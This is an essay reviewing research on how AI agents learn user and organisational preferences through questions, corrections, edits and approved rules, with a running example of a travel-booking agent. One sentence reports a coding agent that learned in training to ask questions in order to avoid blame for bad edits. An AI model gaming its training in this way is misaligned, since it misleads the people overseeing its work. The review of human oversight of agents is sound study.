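An email that reveals someone's salary to the whole firm can't be undone, so the harm shouldn't be measured as 20 minutes of lost time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't safely learn by trial and error because some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do.

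Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes μ. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

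The agent needs a way to generalise from the answers it gets. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

They first show that this is not enough. For any agent whose share of questions falls towards zero, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where an answer about one region reveals nothing about the others. If the number of regions grows faster than the number of questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but together they make a catastrophe almost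 certain. Gulati and colleagues cite only this half of the paper.

The second result is positive, but it adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. Under one of the paper's two measures of complexity, the situations must also not be too concentrated on unusual cases. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor when the present situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. It also asks at random, with a probability that depends on the planned number of steps.

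If n numbers describe each situation, the loss shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and some other factors. For n = 1, the powers are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). The share of steps with a question goes to zero, but slowly. Without the omitted factors, the formula gives questions on 10% of a million steps when n = 1 and 72% when n = 10. These are upper limits, so an actual agent might need fewer questions, but they don't guarantee that it will soon be able to work without help.

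Several of the assumptions fail in an office:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. Dana can change her mind, and her manager may give a different answer.
- The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor. If Dana doesn't know that tickets must be changeable, an agent that learns perfectly from her will keep breaking the rule.
- Similar situations have similar answers. Two documents in one folder can look alike when only one is safe to send, and an agent that can't see the difference will measure the distance wrongly.
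- The agent knows the class of policies that the mentor might follow. Nobody has such a list for an office manager.
- The mentor always answers. The model limits the number of questions but doesn't allow for a mentor who is on holiday or tired of answering.

Still, the algorithm's two reasons for asking are useful because neither depends on the agent's confidence. An agent could ask when a case is unlike any that a person has already settled, and could submit a random sample of its other decisions for checking. Random checks are better at catching confident mistakes, since the agent may wrongly judge a new case to be familiar.

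### When the user doesn't know the answer either

Asking helps only if the person has an answer. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain the boots can handle. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides what a buyer might care about into three kinds of feature. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples before they can judge an "experience" feature, and an explanation before they can judge a "credence" feature, such as the type of fabric.

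In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could fall into different categories for different people.

The team then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target, which requires the agent to find it and the user to recognise it.

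The best results were 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books. Search ability was not the main obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had the user's full preferences from the start and 27.6% when it had to find them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% in a version where users could answer any question and 27.7% in the standard version.

GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of those questions were requests to confirm something the user had already made clear. It ended 37% of conversations after two turns. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, so agents could do better by describing example items more fully.

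CoShop probably understates how much a direct question can achieve. It sorts features for its simulated users by comparing each person's past purchases with the catalogue. As a result, all 100 readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author, and all 100 clothes shoppers needed examples before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof. Most real people could answer both questions immediately. Success also requires finding one particular item, although a real shopper might be happy with another.

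CoShop's users never change a preference once they form it, which makes them easier to serve than real people. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later shopping benchmark, includes preferences that no available product can satisfy and others that a user is unlikely to think of unprompted.

The human study is the better evidence that questions alone are not enough. Dana may not know how much she would pay to avoid an early start until she sees the options. The agent could show her both Madrid flights, with their prices and conditions, and explain that one ticket allows changes. Comparing them would take her little longer than answering a question about departure times.

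### How often agents ask in practice

Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a way to question a simulated user and ran each for 100 sessions on seven office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which is late if the missing information is the goal of the task. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but it is hard to judge from the rate alone whether it asked too much, since every task lacked something. More questions are not always a good sign, because one coding agent learned in training to ask them as a way of avoiding blame for bad edits.

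Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of real use, found that experienced users gave Claude Code full automatic approval more often. The share of sessions with this setting rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching the agent.

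Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic doesn't give the absolute rate in its text. Baumann and colleagues found that open-source developers interrupted agents more often than the agents asked them questions, so the comparison may depend on the users or on what counts as a question.

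Claude Code most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to seek approval for an action in 11%. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). An earlier question might have prevented some of those interruptions, but the data can't show how many. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

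Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, an agent could ask before every irreversible action without interrupting people often, though it would be difficult to recognise those actions in advance.

None of this shows that the shift from approval to monitoring is safe. Anthropic counted how often people intervened but not how many mistakes they missed. For example, 10% of new users' turns might go wrong, and they might interrupt half of those, or 5% of all turns. Experienced users might attempt harder work, so that 30% of their turns go wrong, and interrupt three in ten of those, or 9% of all turns. The interruption rate would nearly double, but the share of turns with a mistake that nobody stopped would rise from 5% to 21%. These error rates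 are invented, but they are as consistent with the published figures as careful supervision is.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the tool, and people with bad experiences may have left long before. Most of the data concern software, where users can often run a test to check whether the agent was right. People may miss more mistakes in work that is harder to check.

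A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that each prompt from an expert sets off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expert sessions also succeed more often, even on similar kinds of work. But a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic says it cannot measure real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning experienced users to approve each action or to monitor the agent, planting known mistakes in their sessions, and counting how many each group caught.

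## Remembering one user's preferences

An agent that keeps notes about Dana has to decide what to write down, which note applies to the current task, and when an old note is no longer true. In February 2026, Liang and colleagues at Meta and Princeton built and tested a deliberately simple memory of this kind in a system called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF).

### How the agent writes and finds a note

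A PAHF note is a short sentence such as "Dana won't fly before 08:00". The system keeps each user's notes separate and stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and lets a program measure how similar two texts are.

When Dana asks for a flight to Lisbon, PAHF computes an embedding of her request and the available flights, then retrieves the few notes most similar to it. A language model condenses these notes to what is relevant to the task, or reports that nothing is. If the request is still ambiguous, the agent asks Dana a question and stores her answer before it acts. If the notes seem to make her preference clear, it books the flight immediately.

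Suppose the agent books an 08:20 flight and Dana replies, "That's still too early on a Monday." If a language model finds personal information in the remark, it summarises the remark as a note, and PAHF looks for the most similar note already in memory. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, the model replaces the old note with one that combines the two. Otherwise, PAHF adds the new note and leaves the old one unchanged.

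A threshold that is too high leaves contradictory notes side by side, and the agent may retrieve either, while one that is too low merges notes that have little to do with each other. Even a sensible merge can lose information. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's memory records that a user called Avery likes herbal tea best but wants iced tea when thirsty. Avery then announces a switch from herbal tea to coffee, and afterwards the memory contains only that Avery's favourite is coffee. Avery may still want iced tea when thirsty, but the agent no longer has a record of that exception.

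### A limit on the number of mistakes

Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many mistakes an agent of this kind makes, under some strong assumptions. Let T be the number of tasks and K the largest number of times that the user's preferences change. Let γ be the share of tasks that are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. On each ambiguous task the agent asks k questions, each with m possible answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

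K + γT·m^(−k).

The K term comes from corrections. After each change of preference, the agent makes one mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent acts correctly until the next change. The other term comes from questions. A well-chosen question with m possible answers cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was, so k questions cut it to at most 1/m^k on each of the γT ambiguous tasks.

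Suppose 30% of 200 tasks are ambiguous, each question has four possible answers, and the user's preferences change twice. Ignoring constants, asking one question about each of the 60 ambiguous tasks leaves 60/4 = 15 mistakes, plus 2 from the changes. Asking two questions about each leaves 60/16 = 3.75, plus 2. If a mistake takes 20 minutes of her time and a question takes one, as assumed earlier, the second round of questions takes an hour and saves nearly four. A third round would take another hour and save 56 minutes, so the agent should stop at two.

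The formula holds γ fixed, but a good memory should lower it. If Dana's answer about Madrid also applies to Lisbon and Edinburgh, those tasks are no longer ambiguous and the agent doesn't need to ask about them. With γ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, asking one question per ambiguous task would leave 5 mistakes instead of 15, and Dana would answer 20 questions instead of 60.

The paper also proves that an agent that ignores corrections can do badly no matter how good its notes once were. Suppose Dana switches from one option to another at a random moment during the 200 tasks, and her requests look the same before and after. Without feedback, the agent can do no better than choosing the old option for the first half and the new one for the second, which produces about 50 mistakes on average. But the proof assumes that the agent stops asking questions once its notes look complete, so it doesn't apply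 to an agent that occasionally checks an old note, for example by asking whether Dana still avoids early flights.

The upper limit depends on the user's feedback being truthful and complete. Dana might say after a delayed trip that she will never use that airline again, and not mean it. PAHF would store the remark and act on it. The paper acknowledges that the system cannot handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

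One correction is even less likely to fix everything that a change of preference has altered. Suppose Dana has a baby. She now accepts early flights because they get her home the same night, avoids hotels, and will pay more to fly direct. When the agent next books a late departure, she may say that she would now take the early one. That corrects the agent's note about departure times but not its notes about hotels and direct flights. If each of the two changes altered three preferences that needed separate corrections, the agent would make six mistakes instead of two.

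The user also has to notice the agent's mistakes before she can correct them. If she still checks only one booking in twenty, the two changes will lead to about 40 mistakes. The theorem is most useful for separating two kinds of error: those where the agent knows it lacks information, so questions help, and those where it is confident and wrong, so corrections help.

### What happened when the preferences changed

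The experiment tests both kinds of error. In the household part, 40 simulated users ask a robot to fetch or put away objects, and the agent picks one of four actions. The users' preferences depend on circumstances. Alex, for example, usually wants black coffee, but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shopping part, 20 simulated users each want a product with no features they find unacceptable, and the agent buys one of three products or nothing. Many of the products have several features the user likes and one that rules them out.

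Each part has four phases:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and goes through a set of tasks several times, with feedback.
2. It faces new tasks for the same users, without feedback, so it has to rely on its notes.
3. It returns to the tasks from the first phase, again with feedback, but the users' preferences have changed.
4. It faces another set of new tasks without feedback, under the changed preferences.

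The household users' preferences are reversed in phase 3, so that Alex now wants an energy drink when drowsy. The shoppers' preferences are reshuffled at random. Each phase has 30 tasks per household user and 45 per shopper.

Liang and colleagues compared PAHF with an agent that had no memory, one that learned only from its own questions, and one that learned only from corrections. The percentages of test tasks that each completed correctly were:

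| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's discussion gives 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its table places them before it.)

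In the household tasks, the question-only agent did worse after the preferences changed than an agent with no memory, at 35.7% against 44.8%. Its outdated notes still looked complete, so it kept acting on them and rarely asked questions. PAHF reached 68.8% because it rewrote its notes when users objected. The comparison is slightly unfair to the question-only agent, since the agent with no memory also improved after the change. The original preferences were deliberately odd, and reversing them probably made them easier to guess. For example, an energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea.

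The question-only agent's score did not collapse in the same way at shopping. It scored 56.0% after the change, more than twice the score of the agent without a memory, possibly because a product has several features and the agent kept finding gaps in its notes to ask about. All three agents with a memory did much better at shopping after the change than before it, which suggests that the two sets of test tasks differed in difficulty. Comparing agents within a column is therefore safer than comparing scores across a row.

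The household agent learned more from corrections than from questions even before anything had changed, at 67.9% against 54.1%. The paper's example of a user called Kate suggests why. Kate tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. When she later says that she is sleepy and wants a drink, the agent brings Coke because its note seems to cover the request. It learns that she prefers tea when sleepy only after she complains. An agent that asks only when it finds no relevant note will learn a user's general preferences but miss the exceptions.

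Adding questions to corrections raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest gain is well within the reported margins of error. Asking helped mainly during the first learning phase, when agents that asked made fewer mistakes on their first attempts. This could still matter a good deal to Dana, since the early bookings affect her too.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model already dated when the paper appeared, ran the agent and simulated the household users. When the researchers switched the agent to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, PAHF's household scores rose to 82.3% before the change in preferences and 78.8% after it, but its shopping scores fell slightly. The question-only agent still scored only 35.1% on the household tasks after the change in preferences. A better model evidently doesn't help much if nothing prompts the agent to ask. Replacing the simple note store with a faster search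 index also made little difference.

These users gave unusually good feedback. They objected to every mistake, repeated the same tasks, and often announced changes in their preferences, as in "I now like Sprite most". The shopping program also named the feature that had ruled a product out. The experiment supports letting users correct an agent after it has learned their tastes, but it doesn't show how well PAHF would work with a user who comments on one booking in twenty.

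### Working out a preference from an edit

A user who doesn't explain what is wrong with an agent's work may still correct it. Suppose the agent drafts an email to a client for Dana, who deletes the formal greeting and cuts the text by half before sending it. The agent then has to infer whether she always wants short emails, or only to this client, or only today.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of this problem, called PRELUDE. In each round, the agent receives a context, such as notes for an email, and writes a draft, which the user edits or leaves alone. The agent aims to keep the total edit distance over all rounds as low as possible. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of words or word fragments needed to turn the draft into the final text. If each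 word counts as one unit, changing "Kind regards" to "Thanks" has an edit distance of 2, for one replacement and one deletion.

Their method, CIPHER, infers a written preference from each edit and files it under the context in which the edit occurred:

1. It finds the one or five earlier contexts most similar to the present one and retrieves the preferences filed with them.
2. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description, such as "brief, informal, no closing".
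3. The agent writes its draft with that description in its instructions.
4. If the user then edits more than a small amount, the language model proposes a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores it. If the user edits little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

That last provision is there because a model asked to explain a draft the user barely edited tends to infer that the user has no preferences. Unlike PAHF, CIPHER never rewrites an old entry. If Dana changed her mind about greetings, both preferences would stay in the store, and the agent might retrieve either or try to combine them.

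In the main test, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played a user who edited them, for 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. The simulated user's preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and a children's story for news, and the agent didn't know which kind it had. Where a method had several versions, the totals below use the best one.

| What the agent used | Edit distance, summaries | Edit distance, emails |
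|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, without an explanation | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, which is 37% and 78% of the reduction possible for an agent that knew the true preferences. Using a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing, since an agent that writes everything as a children's story will annoy a reader who wants bullet points. As with Kate's Coke, the harm came from applying a preference too widely. A note therefore has to include when it applies, or the system has to retrieve it only in the right context.

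CIPHER's notes were often wrong even when they helped. The researchers checked how often an inferred preference was closer to the true one than to those for other kinds of document. In the email task, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the version that left the user with the least editing was right 36% of the time. The other versions scored 44% to 49% but left more editing. A firm that wants people to inspect and correct their notes therefore shouldn't take a drop in editing as proof that the notes are accurate.

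Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of a person's effort. Dana can delete a paragraph in a second, which counts as a hundred words of edits, and spend ten minutes deciding to change "must" to "should", which counts as one.

### What real editors do

There is much less evidence from people. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit 20 summaries. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's drafts and 98 for drafts written with the true preference. But the researchers had told these people which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show that CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences.

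In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment, first with a simulated user and then with people. They compared three agents. One learned nothing, one saw the five previous edits, and one kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, after a single edit both learning agents did better than the agent that learned nothing, and neither improved noticeably in the remaining 19 rounds.

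The 30 people in the final sample each revised ten summaries for an assigned audience, either young children or busy managers. Showing the agent past edits produced no significant improvement. The running list did produce one, but only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to only cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou attributed the improvement largely to tired or uncommitted participants and concluded that neither method had helped.

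Their comparison of the edits suggests that the simulation was so encouraging because the simulated users rewrote extensively and consistently, which made their style easy to detect. When editing for children, people left texts averaging 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o. The agent's notes also didn't help the people much. One note recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but gave no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter. "Keep summaries under 90 words" would have been a better note because it describes the result the user wants rather than the change she made.

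This small study is a weak test of the methods. It left out CIPHER's retrieval of similar contexts, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of those excluded may have been ordinary users. The results also cast doubt on edit distance as a measure. Participants rated how suitable each draft was, and these ratings had a correlation of only −0.32 with edit distance, so a user who leaves a draft unchanged may not be satisfied with it.

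Even a careful edit may not turn a draft into what the person would have written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to match their own style. The edits made the drafts measurably closer to those people's unaided writing, but the finished texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their own. If Dana accepts a slightly stiff email because it is good enough, an agent that treats her final version as the ideal will keep writing them that way.

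*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines this difficulty for systems that train a model on edits instead of writing notes. An edit can serve as an example to imitate, as a comparison in which the edited text is preferred to the draft, or as a penalty based on how much the user changed. If the user fixes only some of the problems in a draft, imitation teaches the model to leave the rest. The comparison requires only that the edited text be better than the draft, which is still true of a partial fix.

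The tests of imitation and comparison used simulated users who applied either all their preferences when editing or only a few at a time. In the summary task, the untrained model's drafts needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Imitating complete edits reduced this to 54%, but imitating partial edits reduced it only to 93%. Learning from comparisons gave 83% with partial edits and 108% with complete ones, which was worse than no training. Combining the two methods gave 21% with complete edits and 36% with partial ones, though for emails it was no better than comparisons alone. The training sets contained 10,000 to 20,000 edits, so this approach suits an established group of users better than someone in her first week of use.

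### Why a small improvement can be enough

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that an agent can learn from partial corrections. In its model, called coactive learning, the agent offers something, the user returns something a little better, and the agent never finds out how good either one was. Examples include search results that a user clicks on and translations that a user corrects.

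Let U(y) be the value to the user of an option y. The agent offers y, the user returns y′, and the best available option is y_best. The user's feedback is α-informative if

U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α[U(y_best) − U(y)],

where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. It is the share of the possible improvement that the user is sure to supply. Suppose the agent's flight is worth 2 to Dana, the best one is worth 10, and she suggests one worth 4. She has supplied 2 of the 8 points that were missing, so this correction satisfies the condition with α = 0.25.

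The agent describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight. It offers the option with the highest weighted total. If the user chooses a different option, the agent adds that option's features to its weights and subtracts the features of the option it offered. With departure time in hours after 06:00 and price in hundreds of pounds, the 06:40 flight at £140 is (0.67, 1.40) and the 10:15 flight at £230 is (4.25, 2.30). If Dana swaps the early flight for the later one, the weight on a late departure rises by 3.58 and the weight on a high price by 0.90. The agent now favours expensive tickets, which is absurd, but it will correct this when she next swaps an expensive flight for a cheaper one at a similar hour.

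The guarantee concerns the average regret, which is how far the agent's offers fall short of the best options on average over T rounds. If the user's true values are also a weighted total of the same features, then

average regret ≤ 2R‖v‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ_t.

Here v is the list of the user's true weights and ‖v‖ its length, R is the greatest length of any option's list of features, and ξ_t is the amount by which the feedback in round t falls short of the α condition. If the feedback always meets the condition, the second term is zero and the regret shrinks towards zero, with the limit on it halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

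The proof is short. Let w be the agent's own weights, which start at zero.

- The agent always offers the option that looks best under w, so the user's alternative never scores higher under w. Because of this, each update adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T.
- Each update also raises the product w·v by exactly U(y′) − U(y), the improvement that the user has just made.
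- The product w·v can't exceed the length of w times the length of v. All the user's improvements together therefore come to at most 2R√T‖v‖.

The user can't keep making large improvements, because each one brings the agent's weights closer to hers. Each improvement is at least a share α of what was missing, so the total missing is at most 1/α times the total improvement. Dividing by T gives the first term of the limit. The agent doesn't need to know α. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

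A low α slows the agent's learning. By the formula alone, a user with α = 0.1 needs a hundred times as many rounds as one with α = 1 to get the same guarantee. In simulated tests with web rankings, the difference in regret was far smaller than tenfold, partly because the simulated corrections were often better than the minimum. With film recommendations, regret fell substantially within some tens of rounds, a realistic number for a travel agent's first months of work. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) cites a result that the agent can learn much faster if the user always returns the best option, with total regret growing only as the logarithm of T.

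Real feedback sometimes fails the condition. In a study of 16 students using Google, Shivaswamy and Joachims moved each student's clicked results to the top of the list. Independent assessors judged the new order better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and no different for the rest. Feedback that makes things worse adds to ξ, and so does any change in the user's true weights.

The theorem doesn't cover CIPHER or PAHF, which store preferences as sentences rather than in weights. But it does suggest that timid edits are less of a problem than no edits at all. A timid edit still helps as long as it improves the draft. But if Dana accepts any flight worth 7 out of 10 without changing it, the agent gets no feedback to help it gain the missing 3 points, and under the formula it can stay 3 points short indefinitely.

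## Bringing the agent up to an organisation's standard

An agent's notes can cover Dana's preferences. But to judge whether a ticket meets its rules, the firm needs a standard clear enough that two people checking the same booking would reach the same verdict.

### Writing a standard that people can apply

"Book sensible tickets" is too vague to judge work by, so the firm has to break it into criteria. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, uses only rules narrow enough for a grader to mark "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" from the record of what the agent did. "The ticket allows changes" qualifies if the record includes the fare conditions, which Dana's confirmation did not. A limit on hotel prices is "not applicable" to a day trip, and counting day trips as passes would make the agent look better than it is.

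Examples help with cases the wording leaves open. The firm could file the £140 ticket as a fail and a freely changeable £230 ticket as a pass. A ticket that allows changes for a £90 fee could go either way, so the firm should name in advance who decides such cases. Otherwise, the agent will tend to follow whoever complained last. If the head of travel is given that role and rules that the fee is acceptable, the ticket becomes another example.

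The criteria will probably change once people start using them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's work. For most of them, the model had listed the names mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. The paper calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade the work, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

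One disagreement from the study shows why agreeing on wording isn't enough. Participants agreed that the lists should contain no hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which searched for the # character and suited only the second participant's meaning.

The study was small and its sessions lasted about an hour. The task was also not the participants' own, so people grading familiar work might start with firmer criteria. Later studies found similar revisions. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared their own judgements of a chatbot's answers with a model's scores, and the mismatches led them to clarify the wording and adjust the scales. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), however, evaluators became more familiar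 with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they confused correctness with depth.

Feedback therefore partly creates the standard, and the new standard may be worse. A manager who has seen twenty unchangeable tickets may come to accept them only because the agent keeps buying them. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats criteria as something to test against real attempts and repair when they pass bad work or fail good work. A firm could do this by hand by grading about twenty bookings, revising the criteria's wording, regrading all the bookings, and having the head of travel approve each change.

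When a language model does the grading, its verdicts may depend little on the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading health conversations without changing the conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them by hand. Stronger judges may do better, but a firm should test its judge this way before relying on it.

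### From a complaint to a rule

Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* follows one correction through the whole process. Snowflake sells the software involved, and the data are synthetic. A user asks a sales agent how many orders a shop had in 2025, and the agent answers 11,450. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes, "Order count looks too high."

The complaint is right but doesn't identify the cause. The software links the complaint to a record of the question, the database query and the results, and a language model drafts a diagnosis that the count may include test orders. The model then drafts a question for the person responsible for the data instead of making this a rule. That person confirms that orders marked INTERNAL are tests and should not count towards any figure, so the correct answer to the original question was 10,891. When a different user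 asks about January to June 2026, the agent retrieves the rule and answers 5,451 instead of 5,734.

Snowflake left three business rules out of the agent's information and then supplied all three through feedback. Accuracy on 33 new questions rose from 48% to 100%. Roughly that gain is to be expected when the questions depend on the missing rules, and it is weak evidence of how well feedback would work in a workplace where nobody knows how many rules are missing. It still makes sense for the user to report that something looks wrong, the model to find a likely cause, and the owner to decide what the rule is.

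*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system from Google Cloud. Agent Gym leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. Each correction rule has conditions, built from 21 operators such as "equals", "contains" and "is greater than", and an action to take if they all hold. Ordinary code checks the conditions, so the same output always triggers the same rules. The action can set a field to a known value, have a language model work out the values for certain fields, or have a model finish a process that the agent stopped too early.

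Suppose an expert in the travel firm objects to the £140 ticket. A language model turns the objection into a proposed rule, "if the ticket allows no changes, reject it", and the system puts the rule through three checks:

1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It checks that the rule catches the £140 ticket. If not, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It runs the conditions on a sample of past cases. If the rule also catches train tickets, which the firm lets people buy at fixed fares, the model adds "and the booking is a flight".

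The system repeats this cycle up to three times. If the rule still catches cases it shouldn't, the expert sees a warning. A rule takes effect only after a person approves it, and the system records who approved it and for which cases. Permanent changes to the underlying rule book need approval from several people. Staff can switch a rule off without deleting it, which helps when the rule goes out of date.

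A bad rule can still pass these checks, because a sample can miss the cases that the rule would damage and an expert can approve it anyway. Omran and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that the checks guarantee a rule's correctness before approval. Their evaluation consists of one working system for processing invoices, with a suite of software tests. They report no accuracy figures, so the evidence shows that the system runs but not that it improves anyone's work. Correcting output afterwards also suits invoices better than travel, where a correction is too late once the agent has bought the ticket. For travel, an operator would have to apply the rules after the agent decides but before it pays.

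### Testing whether a new instruction does more harm than good

An instruction that fixes one mistake can cause others. For example, an agent told to "always check the fare conditions" might use up its limited number of steps before it books anything. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for this problem. It keeps a small library of written instructions for an agent, and a language model proposes additions, changes and deletions after studying the agent's failures. The model first labels each failure by its cause. "Date filter omitted" is a useful label because it suggests a remedy, unlike "wrong answer".

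Before accepting a proposal, GRASP runs the agent on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which it had failed and half of which it had passed. It runs them once with the current library and once with the proposed one. Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes with the current library, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. Let F and R be the same counts with the proposed library. GRASP accepts the proposal only if

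(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

Suppose the current library gives F₀ = 4 and R₀ = 2. A proposal with F = 9 and R = 3 fixes five more tasks and breaks one more, for a net gain of four, but GRASP rejects it because R has risen. A proposal with F = 7 and R = 2 passes. The baseline run is necessary because an agent can fail a task and then pass it on the next attempt with the same instructions. Because the test compares totals, it does not detect when a proposal repairs one of the two broken tasks and breaks a different one, which leaves R at 2.

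The main evaluation used MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up patient records and writes medical orders. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model:

| Version | Test tasks correct |
|---|---|
| No added instructions | 40.6% |
| Best of five rival methods | 67.8% |
| GRASP | 88.8% |
| GRASP without the condition R ≤ R₀ | 81.8% |
| GRASP accepting all of up to four proposals per round | 63.5% |
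| GRASP accepting one untested proposal per round | 40.1% |

Writing one untested instruction per round was no better than writing none, but the acceptance test doesn't fully explain GRASP's advantage. When Moll and colleagues added the test to the five rival methods, all five improved on familiar kinds of task but none improved on new kinds. GRASP kept its library small, at about five instructions on average, and could revise or delete them.

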